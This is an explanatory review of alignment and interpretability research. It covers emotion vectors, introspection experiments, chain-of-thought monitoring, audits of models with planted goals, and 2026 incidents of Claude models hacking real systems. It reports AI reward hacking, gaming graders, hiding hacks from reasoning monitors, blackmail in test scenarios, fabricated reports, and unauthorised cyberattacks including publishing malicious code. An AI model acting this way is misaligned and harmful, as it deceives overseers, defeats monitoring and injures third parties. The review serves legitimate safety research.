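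These results suggest that describing the reward is not enough to explain reward hacking. The tests rewarded the shortcut equally in every condition, but the cheating rate still changed with the emotion vector. However, the "desperate" direction may partly measure a low value estimate, which would follow much the same course, getting worse with each failure and recovering once the model finds a way to pass. Researchers could check this by comparing the direction with a value probe in the same model.

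### Where the assistant's character comes from

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation for why an assistant's behaviour would depend on emotions learned from stories, which Marks and colleagues say others had already proposed in various forms. On this account, a model has to represent what people believe, want and feel in order to predict text about them, so during pretraining it learns to simulate many characters. Post-training, the later stage in which developers train the model to give good replies, selects and refines one of these characters, which Marks and colleagues call the Assistant.

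On this view, one can predict what a training example will teach by asking what sort of character would give that reply. This helps to explain *emergent misalignment*, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They trained models to write insecure code in response to simple requests, and the models also began to express a desire to harm people. The training examples contained no mention of harming people, but someone who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious. Training on the same code does not have this effect when the requests explicitly ask for insecure code, presumably because writing it is then evidence only that the character follows instructions.

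Wang and colleagues (2025) found an autoencoder feature in GPT-4o that strongly controls emergent misalignment and also activates on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips. Paperclips are a stock example in writing about dangerous AI, and it is hard to see how any reward could have taught the model this goal.

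If the persona selection model is right, dangerous motives in AI systems should look like ambition, paranoia or resentment rather than the alien drives that Yudkowsky and Soares expect. But Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an AI system's behaviour the persona selection model explains. They point out that representations carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones. If so, researchers would find a disproportionate number of the carried-over representations and overestimate how human-like the system is.

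A system can also deceive people without containing a deceptive character. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob, who really doesn't know, whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, an auditor who understood both characters perfectly would find that neither was lying, because the deception comes from how the model switches between them.

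Another experiment used a user's message that broke off just before the result of a coin flip, which would decide between a task that Sonnet 4.5 likes and a harmful one that it dislikes. In 88% of its continuations, Sonnet 4.5 wrote the outcome that led to the task it likes, and in 1% it wrote the other outcome. Over many versions of the test, the model from before post-training wrote the two outcomes about equally often. The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected what Sonnet 4.5 wrote as the user. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may affect everything the model writes, or that the underlying network may have acquired preferences of its own.

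More reinforcement learning could make the persona selection model less accurate. Networks that learn chess from reward alone become very good at pursuing a goal without any human character to imitate. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on many real reward hacks. The resulting model seemed to seek reward for its own sake. It went on to commit unauthorised cyberattacks, and the researchers think reward hacking is a plausible cause because the starting version never committed any. These results and the o3 experiments by Højmark and colleagues suggest that optimisation can supply motives as well as select among existing ones. The assumption that AI motives come from training signals therefore seems more incomplete than wrong.

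### The assistant's point of view

Post-training also changes when a model represents the Assistant's reactions. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues compared a model before and after post-training using the J-lens, which lists the words an activation makes a model more likely to say. In their prompt, also about Tylenol, a user who has taken either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams reports that "all my pain is gone". At the word "is", before the user had asked for anything, the lens showed "safe" in the post-trained model for the smaller dose and "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the larger one. Before post-training, it showed words like "pain" and "feels" for both doses.

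The earlier model gave similar replies on the Assistant's turn, but it tended not to represent the assessment until then. The team found the same pattern in nine prompts that asked about something practical and mentioned a death in passing. Words such as "sorry" and "grief" ranked higher in the post-trained model than in the earlier one while the model was still reading the prompt.

After post-training, the lens also shows reactions to the model's own behaviour. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes with no obviously right answer, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, and then forced its reply to begin with the option it liked less. Right after that opening, "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens, much more so than in the earlier model. In 88% of cases the model still argued for the option it had been made to choose, so the lens revealed an objection that the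 text did not.

In another test, the model was told to copy a sentence without thinking about a particular thing. "Damn" appeared in the lens in 82% of trials, compared with 30% before post-training. It never appeared when the model was told to think about the thing. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively take this as a sign that the model monitors its own thoughts, but the word might be a response to the instruction rather than to the model's failure to follow it.

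### Emotions, characters and situations

An active emotion vector doesn't show whose emotion it represents. In the blackmail test, "desperate" was active when the model read a desperate email from the executive, and only later when it weighed its own options. Anthropic describes the vectors as mostly local, meaning they represent whichever emotion matters for the text at hand rather than a lasting mood. An alarm triggered by the "desperate" vector would also go off when the model was helping with a sad novel. The Tylenol test is clearer, because a user whose pain has gone has no reason to sound afraid, so the fear must come from an assessment of the danger. But it could still be the fear that the model predicts a sensible assistant would show.

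A deeper problem is that the researchers started with words for 171 human emotions, so they could find only states that had some connection with those emotions. Peiris points out that the method would miss a state at right angles to all 171 directions. The method also can't separate an emotion from the situations in which people have it. For example, the "desperate" vector might represent something like "few options left", which could make cheating more likely without any emotion. *When emotion descriptors fail*, a forum post, similarly argues that some of these vectors may help models handle conflicting constraints, a function with no neat human equivalent.

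Peiris supports the situational reading with findings from the Mythos Preview system card. When that model tried to prove something unprovable, the "desperate" vector rose, fell when the model settled on a trivial trick, and gave way to "hopeful" and "satisfied" as it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris finds satisfaction with a wrong answer anomalous if the vectors are emotions. This isn't very persuasive, since people are often satisfied with proofs that turn out to be wrong. A more persuasive finding is that steering towards "perfectionist", a personality trait, made the model stop and think before taking destructive actions, as did steering towards unpleasant emotions. Both kinds of steering may simply put the model in a situation that calls for care.

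Goldenberg and Gross, who study human emotion, object that the vectors don't do enough to count as functional emotions. Fear changes what people say, but it also narrows their attention, speeds up their decisions, and lasts for a while. They argue that nothing like this happens in Claude, because each pass through the network has a fixed structure. But what a transformer attends to does depend on its activations, so researchers could add the "afraid" vector for a few sentences and measure whether the model attends more to threats, and whether the change continues after the steering stops.

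*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) accepts that models have a limited form of emotional organisation but denies that this amounts to an emotional character, which it understands, following Aristotle, as a set of dispositions. Anthropic's researchers say that the vectors influence behaviour in ways that resemble some effects of human emotion, but that the mechanism may be unlike the brain's and that none of this shows that the model feels anything.

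Researchers could test whether the "desperate" vector represents a human-like motive or something else that has been given a human-like label. They could build a second vector from unemotional descriptions of running out of options, such as a lost chess position or a scheduling problem with no solution, then remove that direction from the "desperate" vector and steer the model with what remains. If the remainder no longer increased cheating, the emotional name would have been misleading. If it still did, they could use tasks not used to find the vector to test whether it has other effects that people would expect of desperation, such as accepting bad bargains or taking long shots. They would also need to check that these effects appear specifically when the Assistant is in trouble, rather than whenever anyone in the text is.

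## What models report about themselves

Researchers chose the names of the emotion vectors, and some of those names may be misleading. Researchers could instead ask the model what state it is in, but language models were trained on countless descriptions of people's inner lives and could write a convincing answer without drawing on their own internal states. People do something similar, and psychologists have known since the 1970s that they often make up explanations of their own behaviour (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, *Can LLMs Introspect?*, 2026). According to Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026), some scholars think human introspection is an elaborate illusion.

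A report is evidence about a state only if a different state would have led to a different report.

### Injecting a concept

In October 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic published a way to test this, called *concept injection*, in which a researcher puts a known state into a model and then asks the model about it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the experiments. To get a direction for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it replied to "Tell me about dust" and subtracted its average activations for the same request about other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject thoughts into it on some trials, asked whether it detected one, and added the direction to the residual stream at one layer while the model answered:

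new h = h + α × (h for "dust" − average h for other words)

Here α sets the strength of the injection. A second model graded the answers. To succeed, the model had to report an injected thought, identify the concept, detect it before writing the word, and stay coherent. The third condition is meant to exclude cases where the model infers the injection from its own text, since injecting a concept such as dust tends to make a model write about it.

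Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was roughly two-thirds of the way through the network. None of the production models falsely claimed an injection in 100 trials without one, so a "yes" from such a model is strong evidence of an injection. A "no" is very weak evidence against one. If half of all trials contain an injection and every failure counts as a denial, a denial lowers the probability of an injection only from 50% to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.5), or about 44%.

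Lindsey ruled out some simple explanations. The injections didn't make the model say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no. The model might also have claimed to detect something just to get a chance to talk about the injected concept, so another version of the experiment let it discuss any concept it liked if it noticed nothing. It still detected 18% of injections. Some failures were odd, such as when the model, with "ocean" injected, denied noticing anything and added that the ocean remained calm.

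Another experiment tested whether models use their earlier internal states when they haven't been told about injections. Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 for the first word that came to mind on reading a sentence, but wrote the answer, "bread", for it. When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model normally called it an accident. If Lindsey injected "bread" into the activations for the sentence, before the forced answer, the model often accepted the word as its own. Injecting it after the answer didn't have this effect, so the model seems to check what it had been about to say. But the reason it gave for thinking of bread was made up.

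### How models detect an injection

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026) reproduced the main result in open models, including Google's Gemma 3 27B, with 500 concepts. With several wordings of the question, the models detected a moderate share of injections and made no false claims, even when the prompt promised a reward for detecting an injection and a penalty for mentioning any concept.

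The ability came from training on comparisons between replies. Before post-training, Gemma reported an injection on about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. The team also tested OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers have released copies from each stage of training. The copy trained to imitate good replies couldn't distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one. The first copy that could had gone through direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. When the researchers repeated this training, the detection rate was 14 percentage points above the false-alarm rate. With the preferences shuffled, the gap was less than one point. No single subject in the training data was essential, so the ability seems to be a by-product of learning from comparisons.

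Inside Gemma, the team found features in the layers just after the injection that respond to disturbances in many directions. These features suppress later ones that otherwise make the model answer "no". Other mechanisms in later layers produce the concept's name. Naming the concept is less surprising than detecting the injection, because adding a "bread" direction late in a network makes the word "bread" more likely anyway.

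The default "no" partly reflects how developers train models to talk about themselves. The team suspected that models learn to deny having thoughts as part of learning to refuse requests. When they removed the direction associated with refusal, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false-alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. Changing a model's tendency to refuse can therefore substantially change what it reports about itself.

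### Introspection or a general alarm

A model can detect something unusual without identifying the cause as internal. In Lindsey's trials, "someone changed my activations" and "something is odd here" were always true together. Singh and colleagues separated them by adding trials with no injection but an odd user message, something like "You are obsessed with X".

Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern on the original task, but they also often reported an injected thought when only the prompt had changed. When Singh and colleagues let the models choose between an injection, a manipulated prompt and neither, Llama did little better than chance and Qwen mostly chose "neither". The researchers couldn't run this test on the Claude models that Lindsey used, which might do better.

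The same paper also undermines earlier evidence that models can monitor their own activations. Researchers had sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, shown the model some labelled examples, and found that it could label new sentences. But a simple classifier that saw only the input, before any layer had processed it, did as well or better. When Singh and colleagues derived the labels from a direction unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always guessing the more common label. In the earlier experiments, the model had probably just been classifying sentences, without monitoring its activations.

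Singh and colleagues reserve "introspection" for cases where a model represents something about its own representations. By that standard, even detecting every injection wouldn't be enough. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever an activation grew too large would detect many injections without representing anything about itself.

The circuit that Macar and colleagues found is more complicated than this, but it fits the idea of a general alarm quite well. The two teams disagree mainly about whether such an alarm counts as introspection. Either kind of alarm is of limited use to someone who wants to know how much reward a model expects, because it only indicates that something is out of place.

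Shiller's *LLM Introspection* (December 2026) reviewed a year of this work and repeated existing experiments on a wide range of models. He calls the results "fairly messy" and thinks other factors, such as models' trained tendency to deny having mental states, can explain much of the apparent introspection. He accepts that only developers can run these tests on the most plausible candidates for introspection, but argues that those developers now have to show that their models are different.

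Training can improve models' reports about themselves. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters that learned to identify injected concepts, including ones absent from its training, such as "volcano". The researchers could train it because they knew which concepts they had injected, but nobody has comparable correct answers for a model's states during ordinary use.

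### Ordinary self-descriptions

An injected concept is easier to report than an ordinary state because it is strong and unrelated to the conversation, and because the prompt tells the model to look for it. A model's real reasons for an answer fit the conversation, so a mechanism that detects anomalies wouldn't pick them out. When Lindsey left out the explanation and asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the rate of "yes" from 20% to 42%, but just two of the 50 answers suggested that the model had recognised the concept.

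Even a successful report mixes a claim researchers can check with others they can't. When researchers injected the concept "constellations" into Opus 4.1, the model named it correctly, then described Orion and the Big Dipper appearing vividly. The experiment confirms that the model named the right concept but doesn't support the rest of its report.

A model can give a wrong account of how it reached an answer. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimates the sum while another works out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the standard school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

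A model's stated confidence can also leave out information that its network contains. For example, the value neurons that Xu and colleagues found predicted success better than the models' stated confidence did. These models were fairly small, and larger ones may report their confidence better.

Singh and colleagues discuss an experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features of the options. The models could then report the weights fairly accurately, and the experimenters controlled for the possibility that the models had inferred them from the prompt. This is close to reporting a reward function, and it would mean an observer didn't have to reconstruct the weights from many choices. But Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have been recalling a stored fact about themselves. If later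 training changed the choices without updating that fact, the report would be out of date.

### Written reasoning

Most current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text differs from an answer to "what are you thinking?" because the model uses it as input for what it writes next. If a problem takes more steps than the network can carry out in one pass, some of those steps have to go into the text. Written reasoning can therefore be informative even if the model can't introspect.

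Reading a model's reasoning has been useful in practice. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) used an older model, GPT-4o, to look for reward hacking in o3-mini's reasoning on coding tasks. This could reveal far more than watching only o3-mini's actions and outputs.

A model's written reasoning can leave out what decided its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured a certain option. If a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had presumably caused the change. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. These models are old, and a model can easily use a hint without writing anything down, so the figures are weak evidence of how much a current model would reveal during a long task.

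Lindsey's last experiment shows that a model can represent something without writing about it. Opus 4.1 had to copy a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums. It represented aquariums in its middle layers, but the representation faded to its usual level by the final layer. The copied sentence gave no sign of it. Offering the model a reward for thinking about aquariums worked about as well as telling it to.

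### Penalising the report

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not used for any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent over the run, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

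If the signs of hacking are a fair measure of the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model did not mention rose from about 11 to about 46, while the number it mentioned fell from about 89 to about 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement even though the model was hacking more.

In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that the penalty was the cause, although two small runs can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

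A toy example shows why this happens. Suppose an honest attempt at a coding task passes the tests 30% of the time and a hack always passes. The model gets a reward of 1 for passing and loses 1 if it mentions a hack in its reasoning.

| What the model does | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hack, mentioned in the reasoning | 1 | 0 |
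| Hack, not mentioned | 1 | 1 |

With the penalty, an open hack earns less reward than an honest attempt, but a silent hack still earns the most, however large the penalty is. Training can reinforce silent hacking as long as the model sometimes does it, and Google's model already did. The update strengthens whatever computations led to the reward. Omitting a sentence may take only a small change to the network, and the computations that find and use the shortcut can stay the same.

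The penalty can sometimes reduce the hacking too. If a model has to write out a plan before it can carry out a hack, stopping it from writing the plan also stops the hack. This may be why *CoT Monitoring* found that adding a monitor to the reward could produce better-behaved agents when the optimisation was light. With stronger optimisation, models learned to hide their intentions. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, an essay on these results, Zvi Mowshowitz proposes the general rule that developers should never train a model against the method they use to detect misbehaviour. The rule also applies to probes, because a model trained to lower a probe's reading could learn to represent the same thing in a form the probe misses.

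### Less to read

Written reasoning can become less useful without any such mistake. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 solves more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less informative to monitors than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The Anthropic result weakens the main reason to trust written reasoning. A monitor can rely on the text only for tasks that the model can't do without writing out its reasoning, and there are fewer of those as models improve. Mythos 5.2 has less need to write down any particular step, though this doesn't mean that it conceals anything when it does write out its reasoning. Tools that read activations therefore matter more, including the separate models that researchers train to describe those activations.

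Some models can also control what their written reasoning contains when asked. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any current model on CoTControl, a test of this ability. Nobody knew this when Google released the model because the test didn't exist yet. A model with this ability won't necessarily use it to hide anything, but OpenAI warns that reasoning about oversight, in particular, may not stay legible in the text as training continues.

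### What asking can add

Asking a model about itself takes little effort and doesn't require a probe for every possible answer. The answer may include a motive or a misunderstanding that nobody thought to look for, which the investigator can then test by changing the relevant state or the situation. Such a lead can be valuable even if most turn out to be false.

It is harder to show that a model knows something about itself that an outsider couldn't find out as easily. Singh and colleagues describe a strict standard from Song and colleagues (2025), under which a self-report counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than what an outside party could achieve with the same or less computation. Binder and colleagues (2024) met part of this standard by training models that predicted their own behaviour better than other models with the same information could. A model could make such predictions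 by simulating what it would do in a hypothetical situation, without observing any of its internal states. The predictions would still help an auditor who wanted to know how the model will act, but they wouldn't explain why it acts that way.

Several reports from one model aren't independent evidence. The same weights produce its actions, its written reasoning and its later account of both, and the same training may have shaped all three. If developers reward a model for finishing tasks and also for saying it doesn't care about reward, it will probably deny caring about reward whether or not its behaviour depends on what it predicts graders want. Its written reasoning may agree with the denial because training rewarded a consistent character.

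Højmark and colleagues avoided this problem with o3 by changing what the model believed about its grader and observing how the model behaved. An auditor could do the same and also ask the model, before and after the change, what it was trying to achieve. If the behaviour followed the grader's supposed preferences while the stated aim stayed the same, the stated aim would be incomplete. If both changed together, the model's report would have passed one test, but the model might still have inferred a plausible aim from the documents that changed its behaviour.

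## Audits of frontier models and of models with planted goals

Auditors investigate whether a model has unwanted tendencies and where they came from. Because a model with a hidden goal might have a reason to misreport it, auditors also look for evidence in the model's activations. The clearest tests of this method use models in which researchers have planted a goal, because the researchers can then check the auditors' answer.

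### A model trained to please reward models

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which turn activations into text, on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that an earlier Anthropic team had built for such tests. That team trained the model on invented documents about a supposed Oxford paper that listed 52 biases shared by all reward models. For example, reward models were said to give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The team then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

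The auditor was another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it had no knowledge of the earlier study. It could always chat with the Haiku model, and in some conditions it could also use an NLA or a sparse autoencoder, or search the training data. To succeed, it had to report that the Haiku model had knowledge of reward model biases as a documented phenomenon, not just list odd habits such as the chocolate.

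Anthropic reports that auditors without access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and ran the NLA on the reply. Some of the resulting descriptions called the behaviour a known bias of reward models. The NLA's training text didn't include the invented documents, but the NLA started as a copy of the Haiku model, which had been trained on them. It may therefore have mentioned reward model bias partly because the Haiku model had already learned about it. This matters less to an auditor than it would to a scientist, since either way the auditor finds out what the model has learned.

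The success rate is still low. If each audit had an independent 13% chance of success, ten audits would produce at least one correct report about 75% of the time. A grader who knew the answer could pick out the correct report here, but in a real audit, investigators would have to find it among eight or nine wrong ones without knowing the answer.

Auditors who could search only the pretraining data often looked up "reward model" and found the invented documents almost immediately, and an NLA didn't help them. Auditors who could search all the training data did worse because they tended to assume the problem came from later training and searched there. An NLA did help these auditors, mainly by letting them connect a habit to the reason for it. It didn't significantly increase the number of habits they found.

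In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues examined the same Haiku model with the Jacobian lens (J-lens), which lists words that an activation makes a model more likely to say. At the start of each reply, "reward" or "bias" consistently appeared among the top 25 words, whether the prompt asked for a banana bread recipe, the product of 17 and 23, or information about the model itself. Neither word appeared in the top 25 for a comparison model without the planted goal.

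The signal is impressive, but another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues suggests that it may reflect the documents the model was trained on rather than its goals. Other researchers had trained a model on documents about cheating at coding tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks, where it learned to cheat. Gurnee and colleagues gave this model 40 ordinary coding requests, forced each reply to begin with "I", and counted how often words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" appeared in the lens. These words were already common in a copy trained on the documents but not yet rewarded for cheating. Reinforcement learning made them more common. Later safety training made them less common, although the model still misbehaved when it worked as an agent on coding tasks.

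### Why planted goals are easier to find

A planted goal usually has a name. The invented documents described reward model bias explicitly, so the NLA had a phrase to write and the lens had two ordinary words to show. A goal that developed by accident might be a loose collection of tendencies that nobody has described. Anthropic also points out that a real fault might come from extremely rare training data, or from no particular data.

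The researchers also knew where to look. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their NLA on a layer just before the middle of the network because an earlier study had found a feature for reward model bias there. At their usual layer, two-thirds of the way through, the descriptions mentioned particular biases but not reward models. An auditor who knew nothing about the goal might well have chosen the usual layer and missed the answer. Gurnee and colleagues also relied on prior knowledge, counting "reward" and "bias" because they knew how the model had been trained. Without that knowledge, an auditor would have had to pick out those two words from a list of mostly unremarkable ones like "assistant" and "chat".

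Auditors of models with planted goals also have the advantage of a comparison model. Developers can compare a new model with its predecessor, but the two will differ in many ways besides any hidden goal. Anthropic calls the auditing game a toy model of misalignment and interprets its results cautiously.

### Explaining odd behaviour in real models

Audits of real models often start with a model's strange behavior. During training, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, which are shorthand commands that stand for longer code, in a task. It used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. Its written output didn't explain the line. The NLA's descriptions presented the line as a trick to mislead a grader.

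Anyone who read the script would suspect deception, and the NLA's verbalizer could have produced the same guess from activations that encoded only the macro and the false statement. However, *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that Anthropic, using other tools, also found features for concealment and strategic manipulation active while the model was breaking rules. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions of the model, though Anthropic doesn't claim that the final version is free of such behaviour.

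If the NLA's description is right, Mythos Preview represented what a grader would check and used that to break a rule without being caught. The odd-number experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 found something similar, but the reward there was only a line of text in the prompt, while the macro case comes from the model's training.

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied five transcripts, each with a different language. In all of them, the NLA's descriptions mentioned the language well before the model began writing in it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. The model seemed fixated on the idea that the user wasn't a native English speaker. In the Russian example, the user had mentioned vodka, but the descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered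 in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

The team guessed that some training examples contained a prompt translated into English and a reply left in the original language. A model trained on such examples would learn to search English text for hints of the user's "real" language. The team then searched the training data and found such examples. This is some of the best evidence that NLAs are useful, because their descriptions led to a correct prediction about something outside the model. To confirm that the faulty examples caused the model to switch languages, one would have to train it without them and see whether the switching stopped.

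In another test, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a simple arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and told it to use a tool that they had rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned a different number, although its instructions were to report results accurately. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on its own answer. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each autoencoder feature contributed to an output, supported this. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the question, and they influenced the answer more than the tool's result did.

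Whether the model meant to deceive anyone is less clear. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the model noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to hide it. Gurnee and colleagues describe what seems to be the same test, but the J-lens showed related words before the model answered. "Hiding" appeared before the tool had returned anything, and "secret" appeared right after the tool's wrong result. They attribute "hiding" to the system prompt, which described the tool's output as hidden from the user. "Secret" could have the same source, in which case it wouldn't be evidence of a plan to deceive.

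They also used the lens on other cases from the audit of Opus 4.6:

| What the model did | Words in the J-lens |
|---|---|
| Failed to find a bug in some code, then decided to insert one and present it as a discovery | "panic" as it changed its plan, then "fake" |
| Edited a file of performance scores instead of improving the system | "manipulation", "realistic" |
| Had a second agent approve its action, then treated the approval as a human's | "fake", "fraud", "unsafe" |

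In the first case, "fake" appeared before the model had written any word related to deception. But these are examples of known misbehaviour, so they don't show how often the same words would appear during honest work. Programmers often create fake data for tests, so an alarm triggered by every appearance of "fake" might be useless.

Sometimes the lens makes a model's behaviour look less sinister. In a test of the earlier Claude Opus 4.5, the auditor returned invented search results saying that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team and deployed unsafe models. The model left these out and reported made-up progress in interpretability instead. As it read the results, the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", so it had apparently left them out because it recognised that they were planted, rather than to protect its developer's reputation. It still shouldn't have invented the progress,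 but a developer would fix that problem differently from a tendency to cover up bad news.

### Whether a model thinks it is being tested

These audits are informative only if models behave in tests as they do in ordinary use. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Mythos Preview appeared to recognise tests even more often than Opus 4.6. In one run of the blackmail test, where a model could threaten to reveal an affair to avoid being shut down, Opus 4.6 declined. There was no suspicion in its written reasoning, but an NLA description included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

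Nobody can directly observe whether the model believed this, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should affect such a belief and checked whether the NLA's descriptions changed accordingly. For each transcript, they collected descriptions at 50 random tokens in the model's responses. They counted the transcript as showing awareness of a test if a grading model found that at least one of the 50 descriptions referred to one. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97% of them.

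Tests were compared with ordinary use, where a model should have less reason to suspect a test. The method flagged two of 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged less than 1% of ordinary conversations on Claude.ai, but 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive behaviour in coding and 26% from SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark. The rate was above 5% on ten of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote that it was being tested.

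They also steered the model along a direction they had found by comparing a prompt that announced a test with one that didn't. On all six evaluations they tried, the rate rose when they steered towards the announcement and fell when they steered away from it. But the steering itself adds a representation of testing to the activations that the NLA describes, which weakens this evidence.

The last manipulation made the prompts more realistic. For example, Claude rewrote a multiple-choice chemistry problem as a message from someone trying to identify a compound they had just made. Across eleven evaluations, the rate fell or stayed the same, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

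Taken together, the manipulations are good evidence that the measure rises and falls with the model's suspicion. They don't show how suspicious the model is. Since one description out of 50 is enough to flag a transcript, small error rates add up:

chance of a false flag = 1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰

where p is the chance that any one description wrongly mentions a test, assuming the errors are independent. If p is 0.1%, the method wrongly flags about 5% of transcripts. If p is 1%, it flags almost 40%. The method can also miss suspicion. On the blackmail test, the model wrote that it was being tested more often than the NLA detected it, and even descriptions of tokens next to such a statement didn't mention a test.

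On SWE-bench, some descriptions included the benchmark's format. But a model can recognise a familiar kind of exercise without suspecting that someone is checking its honesty, and only that suspicion gives it a reason to behave better than usual.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether such awareness affects behaviour. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the blackmail scenario, the J-lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. The team removed the directions for these and related words, such as "simulation" and "benchmark", and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each. The model then wrote that the situation was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from 0.

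The first result is partly a product of the method, because removing the direction for "fictional" makes a model less likely to write "fictional". The increase in blackmail is harder to explain that way. So recognising the test seems to have been one reason the model behaved well, but not the only one, since the model still declined to blackmail in 93% of runs and usually gave ethical reasons.

The same scenario shows how easily someone could misread the lens. Just before the model replied, the lens showed "leverage", "threatening" and "murder". An auditor who treated these words as a plan would have predicted blackmail, but the unaltered model never attempted it. The words may have represented options the model was considering, or the kind of story it was reading.

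### The cybersecurity incidents of 2026

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In July, Anthropic said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed these were part of a simulation. In September, it withdrew that explanation and admitted that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

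In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a package containing harmful code on PyPI, a public site where programmers share and download Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that everything was simulated.

Anthropic's investigators restarted the model from various points in the transcript and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but went on attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. They also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of the original actions one at a time, without the preceding conversation. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real, which suggests that the model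 in the original run had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

The activations contributed less. Anthropic concludes that they "weakly suggested" that some of the model's statements conflicted with its internal state or expressed more confidence than that state indicated. They also weakly suggested that an internal research model that broke into other systems had rationalised the evidence to keep going. Claude Opus 4.7 was easier to interpret because it wrote that its target was a real company and assumed the company was part of the exercise. When investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

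The investigators learned most from changing the situation and watching what the model did, as Højmark and colleagues had done with o3. The internal evidence supported the same conclusion but would not have been enough to establish it alone. A monitor that read only the written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. When Anthropic tested such a monitor on the transcript, the model's claims about a simulation misled it. Anthropic also acknowledges that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

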